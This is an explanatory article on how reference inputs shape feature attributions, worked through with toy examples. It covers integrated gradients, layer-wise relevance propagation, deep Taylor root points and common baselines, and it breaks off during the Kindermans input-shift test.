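# Counterfactuals as reference inputs for attribution methods

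## What an attribution measures and why it needs a reference input

Feature attribution explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes one input and one output of the model and gives each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a laboratory value) a number for how much it contributed to that output. Developers use these numbers to check what a model relies on. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) scored the pixels of a retina photograph for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. Reassuringly, the scores were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. The scores for another network, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, were less reassuring because they showed that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

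Most of these methods compare the explained input with a second input, called the reference input or baseline, and divide the difference between the model's two outputs among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every additive method (one whose scores are meant to sum to a fixed total) needs a reference, either chosen by the user or built into the method. Researchers have not agreed on what the reference should be, and a different reference can produce a completely different explanation of the same prediction.

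### Scores, gradients and maps

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel intensities of a photograph, and returns a score for each class. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) treats it as separate functions, one for each class, such as "dog" or "cat". Each function is high when its object is in the picture and low when it is not. An attribution explains one of these functions at a time, written $f$, for an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. In practice $f$ is often the logit of a class, which is the raw score before the network converts all its scores into probabilities.

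The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is a list of slopes, one per feature. The slope for feature $i$, written $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes when only $x_i$ changes by a tiny amount. A heatmap, or attribution map, shows one number per pixel, arranged in the shape of the image and coloured by size. The earliest such maps showed the gradient.

Drawing an attribution map involves further choices. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article on reference inputs, adds up each pixel's attribution scores over the colour channels, takes the absolute value and caps the result at the 99th percentile. Because the absolute value removes the sign, a bright pixel on such a map may have raised or lowered the model's output.

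A slope is a poor measure of a feature's contribution, as a one-feature example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the only feature no credit, even though setting that feature to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

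Trained networks do this too. The same interactive article tracks the output of Inception V4, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, along a series of blends from a reference image to a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then quickly flattens, an effect usually called saturation.

Deleting features one at a time can also make important features look irrelevant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs whose output stops changing once the inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so both look irrelevant.

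The slope at $x$ doesn't measure how much the output changed from some other level to its present one. Measuring that change requires a starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people reason in the same way when they assign blame, comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. A network has no built-in way to represent the absence of a cause, so a particular input has to represent it.

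Some attribution methods use an implicit reference input. One popular method multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature, and Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this amounts to a comparison with an input of all zeros. Their method, DeepLIFT, leaves the choice of reference to the user, and they advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

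### Integrated gradients

The method with the most explicit reference is integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced. With $x'$ for the reference input, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ gives the points on the straight line from the reference, at $\alpha = 0$, to the explained input, at $\alpha = 1$. The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along that line. IG multiplies this average slope by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value.

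On the one-feature function above, with the reference at 0 and the input at 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so their product, the attribution, is 1. This equals the rise in the output, even though the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0.

The match is no accident. IG has a property called completeness: its attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. The proof takes a few lines. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$, the output seen as a function of the position on the line. As $\alpha$ grows, each feature moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule

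$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

We integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. The right side becomes the sum of the IG attributions.

The theorem needs $f$ to be reasonably smooth, but networks made of ReLUs have kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that $f$ is continuous everywhere and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas object that this is too weak, because the theorem fails for Cantor's staircase, a curve that satisfies the assumption and climbs continuously although its slope is zero almost everywhere. They instead require that the output change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves, and that $f$ have a gradient at almost every point of the line in question. The second condition can fail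 even for a simple function such as $\max(x, y)$, which has a kink along the whole line $x = y$ and therefore no gradient anywhere on a path that follows it. The corrected proof holds for common networks.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value, though one of their translation networks needed 100 to 1,000. If the attributions do not add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as completeness requires, the sum needs more points.

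The equal weighting of the points also matters. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) includes a variant of the formula that weights some parts of the line more than others, and in general its attributions do not sum to the difference. The path does not have to be straight, since any smooth path between the two inputs gives the same total. But a different path can divide that total differently, so the path is another choice besides the reference.

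Completeness holds for every reference input, including a black image, a photograph of a bus and random static. It is a useful guarantee that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on $x'$, but it doesn't help us choose $x'$.

### One prediction, three references

A model simple enough to work out by hand shows how much the attributions depend on the reference input. Let $f = 2a + b$, and let the explained input be $a = 1$, $b = 3$, so that the output is 5. The slopes are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$ everywhere, so they don't need averaging, and IG reduces to slope times distance from the reference input $(a', b')$. This gives $2(1 - a')$ for the first feature and $3 - b'$ for the second.

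| Reference $(a', b')$ | Output at the reference | Difference to explain | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. With (0, 0) as the reference, both features get credit, and $b$ gets more. With (1, 1), $b$ gets all the credit, because $a$ is already 1 in the reference and so can't account for any difference. With (0, 3), $a$ gets all the credit, because $b$ is already 3 in the reference.

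The references in the last two rows both have the output 3, so both attributions explain why the model returned 5 rather than 3, yet they credit different features. With other references that have the output 3, the split changes again, to 1 and 1 against (0.5, 2) and to −2 and 4 against (2, −1). Fixing the reference's output therefore fixes the total credit but not how it is divided between the features.

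The rows differ because they answer different questions, not because IG is defective. The model is linear, so saturation, kinks and the choice of path can't explain the differences. An attribution answers the question "why this output rather than that one?", which is incomplete until "that one" is specified as the output at a particular input, the reference. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, defend this reading for attributions based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) condenses it to "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where $r$ is the reference.

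Nonlinear models behave the same way. Sarpong and Commey take the product $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), where the output is 1. IG splits the credit evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$ when the reference is (0, 0), but gives it all to $x_2$ when the reference is (1, 0), even though the output is 0 at both references. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), which compares attribution methods, warns more generally that a feature with a large score against one baseline can be irrelevant against another.

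A feature can score zero even when the model uses it, so a zero is easy to misread. In the second row of the table, $a$ scores zero although it has the larger coefficient. In a more serious example from the interactive article on baselines, a model has learned to treat low blood sugar as dangerous, the reference is all zeros, and a patient has a blood sugar level of 0. The patient's blood sugar scores zero because it equals its reference value, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

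In Merrick and Taly's example, the reference is a whole population. A toy hiring model for a moving company looks at two yes/no features, whether applicants are male and whether they lift well, and returns 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. For a man who lifts well, two Shapley-based methods, KernelSHAP and IME, both assign 0 to lifting, but KernelSHAP assigns 0.10 to being male and IME assigns 0.50.

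The gap comes entirely from the reference. KernelSHAP compares the man with the actual pool of applicants, who are 90% male, so the average output is 0.9 and only 0.1 remains to explain. IME draws the feature values uniformly, which makes the average output 0.5. Sex is the only feature that affects this model's output, so an auditor would be wrong to read the 0.10 as a sign that it hardly matters.

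### Which reference?

Users of IG know that they have chosen a reference input. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as passing the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, and dividing it so that the inputs' shares add up to that score. Users of LRP don't supply a reference input, but the method may still depend on one implicitly.

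Where the choice is open, candidates include black images, blurred images, noise and averages over the training data. The interactive article tried several of them in 2020 but did not name a best one. A more recent candidate, the counterfactual, comes from another branch of research on explanation. It is an input close to $x$ for which the model gives a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) propose generating a healthy version of each patient's own scan and using it as the reference for IG.

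As the table above shows, a feature that has the same value in both inputs scores zero. Counterfactuals are attractive as references because one that differs from the scan only where the disease is would keep the attribution there. But with any reference, the attribution depends on where the reference differs from $x$, and the generator determines where a generated reference differs. The open problem is whether a counterfactual makes a better reference than the older candidates, for which questions, and how to tell.

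## The reference point hidden in layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides the output score according to a set of propagation rules, several of which come from a theory in which every neuron has its own reference point. Whoever picks the rules in LRP makes the choice of reference point that IG leaves to the user.

### Passing the score backward

A network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and (in the networks that matter here) applies ReLU to the sum. Let $x_j$ be the output of neuron $j$ in one layer and $w_{jk}$ the weight that connects it to neuron $k$ in the next. It saves notation to treat the bias as a weight $w_{0k}$ on an extra input $x_0$ that always equals 1. Then

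$$x_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_{j \ge 0} x_j w_{jk}\Big).$$

LRP starts at the output neuron for the explained class and gives it a relevance equal to its score $f(x)$. Relevance is the usual LRP term for attribution, and hidden neurons receive it as well as input features. LRP then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and sums the shares each of those neurons receives. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input.

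The conservation principle says that no relevance appears or disappears on the way, so that every layer has the same total:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_i R_i .$$

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare LRP's conservation of relevance to an electrical circuit, where current balances at every junction and therefore across the whole circuit. Completeness is a closer comparison for our purposes, because LRP's attributions sum to $f(x)$, as completeness would require for a reference whose output is zero.

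Conservation barely constrains where the relevance goes. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two absurd maps that satisfy it. One spreads $f(x)$ evenly over all the pixels of every image, and the other puts all of it on the first pixel. The resulting map therefore depends mostly on the rules for dividing the relevance.

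### Four rules

The basic rule, LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to its sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{l \ge 0} x_l w_{lk}}\, R_k .$$

Take a single neuron $h = \max(0, a + b - 1)$ with inputs $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. Its output is 2. Suppose its relevance is also 2. The contributions are 2 from $a$, 1 from $b$ and −1 from the bias, and LRP-0 assigns these same values as relevances. They sum to 2, but the bias isn't an input feature, so its share isn't propagated further and the two features end up with a total relevance of 3. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that this is one reason conservation holds only approximately in practice.

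The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\varepsilon + \sum_{l \ge 0} x_l w_{lk}}\, R_k .$$

The extra term absorbs some relevance, especially when the contributions to a neuron are weak or cancel each other. Samek and colleagues use 0.001 in one of their experiments. With an exaggerated value of 2, the example neuron assigns 1 to $a$, 0.5 to $b$ and −0.5 to the bias, and $\varepsilon$ absorbs the remaining 1.

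The gamma rule favours positive weights. It replaces each $w_{jk}$ by $w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+$, where $w^+$ means the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{l \ge 0} x_l (w_{lk} + \gamma w_{lk}^+)}\, R_k .$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the example neuron gives 1.6 to $a$, 0.8 to $b$ and −0.4 to the bias. As $\gamma$ grows, the negative weights matter less and less, and in the limit only the positive ones count. That limit is the z-plus rule, written here for a neuron whose bias is zero or negative:

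$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{l \ge 1} x_l w_{lk}^+}\, R_k .$$

It gives 4/3 to $a$ and 2/3 to $b$, which sum to 2. The rule is also called alpha-1-beta-0 because it is the $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ case of a family of rules that send $\alpha$ times a neuron's relevance along its positive contributions and $-\beta$ times along its negative ones, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$.

So one neuron has produced four different pairs of scores. Samek and colleagues recommend using LRP-0 only at the very top of a network, epsilon for the fully connected layers near the top, and gamma or an alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below, which apply small filters across the image. Their argument is partly practical and partly about how far each rule's hidden reference lies from the data.

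### Expanding around a root

That argument comes from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point $\tilde x$ by its value and slopes there:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde x) + \sum_i (x_i - \tilde x_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x).$$

If $\tilde x$ is a root point, so that $f(\tilde x) = 0$, the first term drops out and the others divide $f(x)$ among the features. Each of these terms is a distance from a reference multiplied by a slope, as in IG, but the slope is taken at a single point instead of averaged along a line. A root point for the whole network is therefore a reference input at which the model's output is zero.

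In 2015, Montavon and colleagues illustrated a good root with a photograph of a building among trees. The root is the same photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky unchanged. In general, a good root removes the object that the model detects while staying as close as possible to $x$. It could be, for example, the nearest point at which $f$ is zero. This description is very close to that of a counterfactual.

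They didn't build their method on such an image because searching for the nearest root of a deep network is slow and may fail. Samek and colleagues add that many roots lie within reach of $x$ but only a few are on the data manifold, and that deep networks behave erratically even slightly off it. The search can therefore easily end at an adversarial example.

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time. It treats the relevance of neuron $k$ as a function of the layer below and looks for a root of that function. A ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is active, so the expansion is exact and the roots are easy to write down.

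The decomposition assumes that the relevance arriving from above is $R_k = x_k c_k$, with $c_k$ positive and constant. Multiplying a ReLU neuron by a positive constant only rescales its weights, so the relevance can then be decomposed like an ordinary neuron. Montavon and colleagues argue in their 2017 tutorial that $c_k$ is nearly constant because the activations affect it only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect of any single activation.

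### One neuron and its roots

The example neuron $h = \max(0, a + b - 1)$ is active where $a + b$ exceeds 1, and both its slopes are 1 there. Its usable roots lie on the edge of the active region, the line $a' + b' = 1$. The slope jumps at this edge, and the convention is to use its value from the active side. The expansion then gives $2 - a'$ to $a$ and $1 - b'$ to $b$. These sum to $3 - (a' + b') = 2$ for every root on the line, so conservation doesn't determine which root to use.

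| Root $(a', b')$ | How to find it | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1/3) | Go from the input towards (0, 0) until the output reaches zero | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 0) | Take the root nearest to the input | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | Keep $b$ as it is and lower $a$ | 2 | 0 |

The first root reproduces the z-plus rule. Montavon, Bach and colleagues search along this line when the inputs come from another ReLU layer, since such inputs can't be negative and no point on the line has negative values. The second root yields the $w^2$ rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and was meant for inputs that may take any value. None of the rules above picks the third root here, but it is just as legitimate, because it has no negative values, the neuron's output there is zero, and the expansion is exact. As with IG, $b$ gets nothing because its value is the same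 in the reference.

A separate rule for pixels, $z^{\mathcal B}$, uses the smallest and largest values a pixel can have. If $a$ and $b$ were pixels with a smallest value of −1, the search would run from the input towards (−1, −1) instead of (0, 0). The root would then be (0.8, 0.2), and the credits would be 1.2 and 0.8. So a pixel's permitted range can affect its score even when the neuron and the image stay the same.

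Montavon, Bach and colleagues compared the rules on a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. Each input showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Squared gradients assigned considerable relevance to the empty border of the image. Searching for the nearest root of the whole network gave selective but incomplete maps. The $w^2$ and $z^{\mathcal B}$ rules both gave blurred maps, but the $z^{\mathcal B}$ maps were complete and well aligned with the digits, while the $w^2$ maps were slightly misaligned. In this comparison, choosing a root for each neuron worked better than choosing a single root for the network, but the network was very small and the maps were judged largely by eye.

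These roots differ from an IG reference in one important way. Each neuron has its own, and above the first layer it is a list of activations rather than an image. There is in general no single picture $x'$ that a user could look at to see what LRP compared the input with. (Running a counterfactual through the network would supply a reference for every neuron at once, an idea that has a section of its own below.)

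### When LRP compares with zero

LRP-0 is the exception because its reference is easy to identify. In a ReLU network, applying LRP-0 at every layer gives exactly the output's gradient multiplied by the input, which Shrikumar and colleagues identified as a comparison with an all-zeros input.

The proof works down from the top. Suppose that the relevance of every neuron $k$ in some layer equals $x_k\, \partial f/\partial x_k$, as it does at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the slope is 1. For an active neuron, the denominator in LRP-0 is the neuron's own output $x_k$, which cancels the $x_k$ in its relevance. Inactive neurons pass nothing down. What remains is

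$$R_j = x_j \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} = x_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

where the last step is the chain rule. The argument needs ReLU neurons, the bias in the denominator, no $\varepsilon$, and the same rule throughout. A single layer with z-plus breaks the equality.

The correspondence is even closer in a network without biases. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the slopes stay the same along the line from $x$ to zero. The 2017 tutorial uses this to place a root next to zero, in the same linear piece of the function as $x$, so the scores sum exactly to $f(x)$. IG with a reference of zero averages the slopes along that line, and because the slopes are constant, it gives the same attributions.

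Biases make the two methods disagree. For the example neuron, LRP-0 gives 2 and 1, while IG from (0, 0) gives 4/3 and 2/3. The IG values are smaller because the neuron outputs zero for the first third of the line, so the average slopes are only 2/3 of the slopes at the input. The discrepancy shows that zero isn't a proper root here. The output at (0, 0) is zero, but the slopes there are also zero, and the linear piece that contains the input would give −1 if extended to that point.

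The epsilon rule moves the reference part of the way from zero to the input. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the example neuron's reference is (1, 0.5), which is halfway to the input and gives an output of 0.5. Samek and colleagues attribute the rule's greater stability to the shorter distance between reference and input. They advise against LRP-0 for deep networks because its reference at the origin is "far from actual data point" and likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation.

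The shade that zero represents also depends on how the images are coded. In Samek and colleagues' experiment, pixel values run from 0 to 1, so zero is black. In the two-digit experiment, they run from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, so zero is a dark grey. Under LRP-0, a pixel with the value zero gets no relevance, however much the network relies on it. The input-shift test in the next section exposes this weakness.

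### Sixt and Landgraf's critique

Root points can justify preferring one rule to another only if there is a criterion for choosing the right roots. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory doesn't provide one.

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, each with constant slopes. A first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same region as the input. Outside that region the slopes may be quite different, and the error has no guaranteed bound. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer can't enlarge the region in which a root is admissible. In the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the admissible region around an input can be tiny. This undermines one motive for the layered method, which was to avoid the tiny, uninterpretable differences between an input and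 the nearest root of the whole network.

They then ask what the theory yields if one does choose admissible roots. Suppose first that the roots do not change when the input changes slightly. The decomposition then reduces to the gradient at $x$ times the distance from the root, plus any relevance remaining at the root. With a root at zero, this is again gradient times input, the noisy quantity that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on.

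If the roots instead move with the input, as they do in the z-plus and $w^2$ rules, the theory permits any explanation. This is because the expansion one layer down uses the slopes of the credits, and those slopes depend on how the roots move.

The example neuron shows how this happens. Take the z-plus root (2/3, 1/3), which gives $a$ a credit of 4/3. If the root is fixed, the credit of $a$ is $a - 2/3$, which doesn't depend on $b$. If the root moves as z-plus prescribes, the credit is $a - a/(a+b)$, which changes with $b$ at a rate of 2/9. The root could also move as $a' = 2/3 + K(b - 1)$ and $b' = 1 - a'$, for any number $K$. It would still be a root for every nearby input and still equal (2/3, 1/3) at the input (2, 1), but the credit of $a$ would change with $b$ at a rate of $-K$. All three choices give the same credits on this layer. On the layer below, their credits can differ by arbitrarily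 large amounts, provided that $a$ and $b$ have different roots there (with a shared root, the effects of $K$ would cancel).

In practice, LRP treats $c_k$ as constant and applies the formula without computing these rates, so a given rule produces one definite map. The critique removes the claim that the theory singled out the rule, although the map is still not arbitrary. LRP then depends heavily on the assumption that $c_k$ is constant. In reply to the dilution argument, Sixt and Landgraf argue that $c_k$ can be constant only while the root stays in the input's linear region, and that no rule enforces this.

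They tested this on a small network of three ReLU layers, 10 neurons wide, with random weights and biases at or below zero. For 1,000 random inputs, they explicitly computed the roots behind LRP-0, gamma with $\gamma = 1$, $w^2$ and z-plus, and compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. If the theory's condition held, the two gradients would always match. Every rule had roots where they didn't, and for one rule they matched at only 38.70% of the roots. For the same rule, 13.85% of the roots produced exactly the same output as the input, which left no difference in output to explain.

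Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so even the 38.70% is an upper bound. The network was tiny and untrained, but that was enough for the counterexample Sixt and Landgraf wanted, and they expect deeper networks to do worse. The experiment doesn't measure how much misplaced roots distort the maps of a trained network.

A second, more practical experiment tested the z-plus rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. An earlier study by Arras and colleagues had found that the maps highlight the object in question very well. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same type, and with maps for a different question. The highlighted area moved when they changed the question, but changing the answer made hardly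 any visible difference.

They trace this to earlier work by Sixt and others. Z-plus multiplies matrices with no negative entries, and such products quickly converge to a single pattern, whatever the upper layers contain. A map that looks the same for "cube" and "sphere" can show where the object is, but not why the network answered one rather than the other.

### The case from performance

The developers of LRP also defend it on the grounds that its rules work in practice. Anders and colleagues write that LRP gives excellent results when users follow the published guidelines for matching rules to layers, and they complain that popular software often offers only LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon. On this view, the formulas are justified by their results on real networks, and deep Taylor decomposition only motivates them. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that one such combination of rules, z-plus in the convolutional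 layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones, makes the maps respond to the class again, though they add that the maps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers.

The 2017 tutorial proposed choosing rules by a test called pixel-flipping. The test removes features in order of relevance, highest first, and tracks how quickly the model's score falls. A steep fall means the map found features the model depends on. The tutorial also calls for continuity, meaning that nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical explanations. For the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient switches all the credit from one input to the other at $x_1 = x_2$, whereas the deep Taylor rules shift it smoothly.

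Recent pixel-flipping results support this defence. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares attribution methods on 565 test images and three image classifiers. On a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution, a version of LRP adapted to attention had the best (lowest) average score over the first 20% of removals, 6.43. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 7.02, and the plain gradient scored 8.08. On the two convolutional networks, the best methods were LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma.

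But the same study also replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps lost their structure. On one of the convolutional networks, the LRP-epsilon maps kept a rank correlation of 0.341 with the originals after every layer had been randomized. On the transformer, an alpha-beta map kept a correlation of 0.454, the highest of any method tested. So the rules that do well at finding important pixels can still produce maps that depend a fair amount on the image and the architecture rather than on what the network learned.

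Another problem with relying on pixel-flipping is that removing a pixel means replacing it with something. The tutorial's demonstration sets patches to black, and the tutorial acknowledges that the result depends to some extent on how one removes features. Pixel-flipping can rank the rules for a given replacement, but that replacement is itself a reference input, and it may favour methods that already compare the input with a similar reference.

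### A derivation without root points

*Playing the Network Backward* also offers a new theory of the rules that does not use root points. It describes the backward pass as a two-player game on the network's graph. Play starts at the output neuron and moves down one layer at a time. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is chooses which input to move to, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The credit for a feature is the weight of the paths that reach it on the first player's turn minus the weight of those that reach it on the opponent's.

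The players also get a bonus, scaled by a temperature $\tau$, for spreading their choices over several inputs. At $\tau = 1$ the best strategy is to choose each input with a probability proportional to its contribution, and the credits equal those of the alpha-beta rules. In the example neuron, $a$ contributes 2 and $b$ contributes 1, so two thirds of the paths go to $a$ and the credits are 4/3 and 2/3, as under z-plus. The game covers the whole alpha-beta family, of which deep Taylor decomposition had derived only z-plus.

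This derivation doesn't depend on linear regions, so Sixt and Landgraf's objections to root points don't apply to it. But it doesn't settle which rule is right. At other temperatures, a player chooses in proportion to the contributions raised to the power $1/\tau$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the paths in the example go to $a$ and the credits become 2 and 0. As $\tau$ grows without limit, they approach 1 and 1. The roots (0, 1) and (1, 0) produced these same splits, so the credits now depend on the choice of temperature instead of the choice of root. The paper acknowledges this, calling its results "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities".

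Its experiments with the temperature show that the choice matters in practice. On the transformer, a version with $\tau = 0.4$ and some other adjustments put 0.711 of its attribution inside the outline of the object, against 0.509 for the plain alpha-beta rule. It did worse on pixel-flipping, at 7.48 against 6.97. Its sharper map matches the outline a person would draw more closely than the plain rule's flatter map does, but it reflects what the network responds to less accurately.

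The comparison with zero also remains under the new theory. A pixel whose value is zero contributes nothing to any neuron in the first layer, so no path can end at that pixel and it gets no credit, just as if zero were the method's explicit reference.

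## Reference inputs meant to contain no information

The zero in LRP-0 is a by-product of its formula, but users of IG often choose zero deliberately, to represent the absence of the features they are scoring. Researchers call this absence missingness. The idea comes from game theory, where absence is well defined. As Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee explain in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a player is either in a coalition or out of it, and the payoff is known in both cases. An image classifier has no equivalent way to leave out a pixel, because any value it receives for that pixel is a colour.

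### The original advice

Sundararajan and colleagues ask two things of a good reference. The first is that the model's score on it should be near zero. By completeness, the attributions then sum to roughly $f(x)$, so a reader can treat them as shares of the model's output without considering the reference.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues that a near-zero score isn't enough to make an image a good reference. Someone could make an adversarial example by altering a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its "elephant" score is zero. If this image were the reference for elephant photographs, the attributions could contain artefacts of the altered microscope. The paper therefore says the reference should also convey "a complete absence of signal". For object recognition, it recommends a black image. It says random noise would also qualify, though black may give cleaner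 pictures of edges.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the first requirement. When they feed a black image to DETR, an object detector that draws a box around each object and scores its class, it still returns boxes and class scores. They argue that it is almost impossible to find an input that brings every output to zero. They think the requirement looked workable only because people mostly applied IG to classifiers that end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and pushes those of unlikely classes towards zero.

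This seems right, and the rule can also fail for classifiers. If a model has two classes whose probabilities sum to 1, a reference that scores near zero for one class scores near 1 for the other, so the reference still contains signal.

Cui and Fan would choose the reference by looking at the input alone. They accept any image as the reference, provided that the user reads the result as explaining the difference from that image. They still default to black, arguing that people and models both understand a picture through its pixel values, which implicitly start at zero.

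### Black, white, blurred and random images

A three-pixel detector is enough to show how the usual reference inputs affect attributions. Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let $f = p_1 - p_2 + p_3$, which is high when a dark pixel sits between two bright ones. The explained input is (1, 0, 1), with an output of 2. The model is linear, so IG is again slope times distance.

| Reference | Its pixels | Output there | Credit to left, middle, right |
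|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| White | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blurred (all three averaged) | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Farthest possible image | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The black reference satisfies both of the original requirements, but the dark pixel in the middle gets no credit because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero there. The same happens with real photographs: in one of Sturmfels and colleagues' examples, the attribution map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. A white reference gives no credit to white pixels, and any other constant colour gives none to pixels of that colour.

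Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge a defence of this behaviour. If the reference stands for absence, a feature that equals its reference value is absent and should score zero. This works as long as black means that nothing is there, but black is the colour of much of a killer whale's body.

They also tried to remove the blind spot with a maximum-distance reference, which sets each pixel to whichever end of its range is farther from its value in $x$, so that no pixel can match. This produces a crude negative of the photograph, which contains a great deal of information about it. In the table, its output is −1, so it even counts as evidence against the pattern.

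Using a blurred copy of the input as the reference assumes that the information is in the detail. This is intuitive because a heavily blurred photograph looks to a person as if the information has been removed. A pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when the image is blurred, so it gets little credit. If the three-pixel input were all white, its blurred copy would be identical and every pixel would score zero. The maps therefore favour edges and texture, and a model that recognises the sea by a large area of even blue could look as if it ignored the water.

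Uniform noise draws every pixel at random from its full range, so it favours no colour. Some random pixels will land close to the input's values, which removes the attribution there, so a single draw leaves artefacts in the map. Averaging the attributions over many draws helps, but it assumes that pixels are independent, which is not true of photographs.

A Gaussian variant adds random noise to the image being explained. Unless the noise is strong, the picture is still visible in the reference. The resulting method is close to SmoothGrad.

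### Kindermans and colleagues' input-shift test

The meaning of zero depends on how the data are coded, as it does with LRP-0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) based a test on this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 to 1. They then shifted every image by −1, so that the pixels ran from −1 to 0, and made a second network to match the shifted images.

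The second network needs no training. A first-layer neuron computes $w^\top x + b$, and if every input becomes $x + m$, changing the bias to $b - w^\top m$ cancels the shift:

$$w^\top (x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b .$$

Everything above the first layer is then unchanged. The two networks have the same weights and gradients, give the same output for every digit, and are both 98.3% accurate. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should explain them identically, a property they call input invariance.

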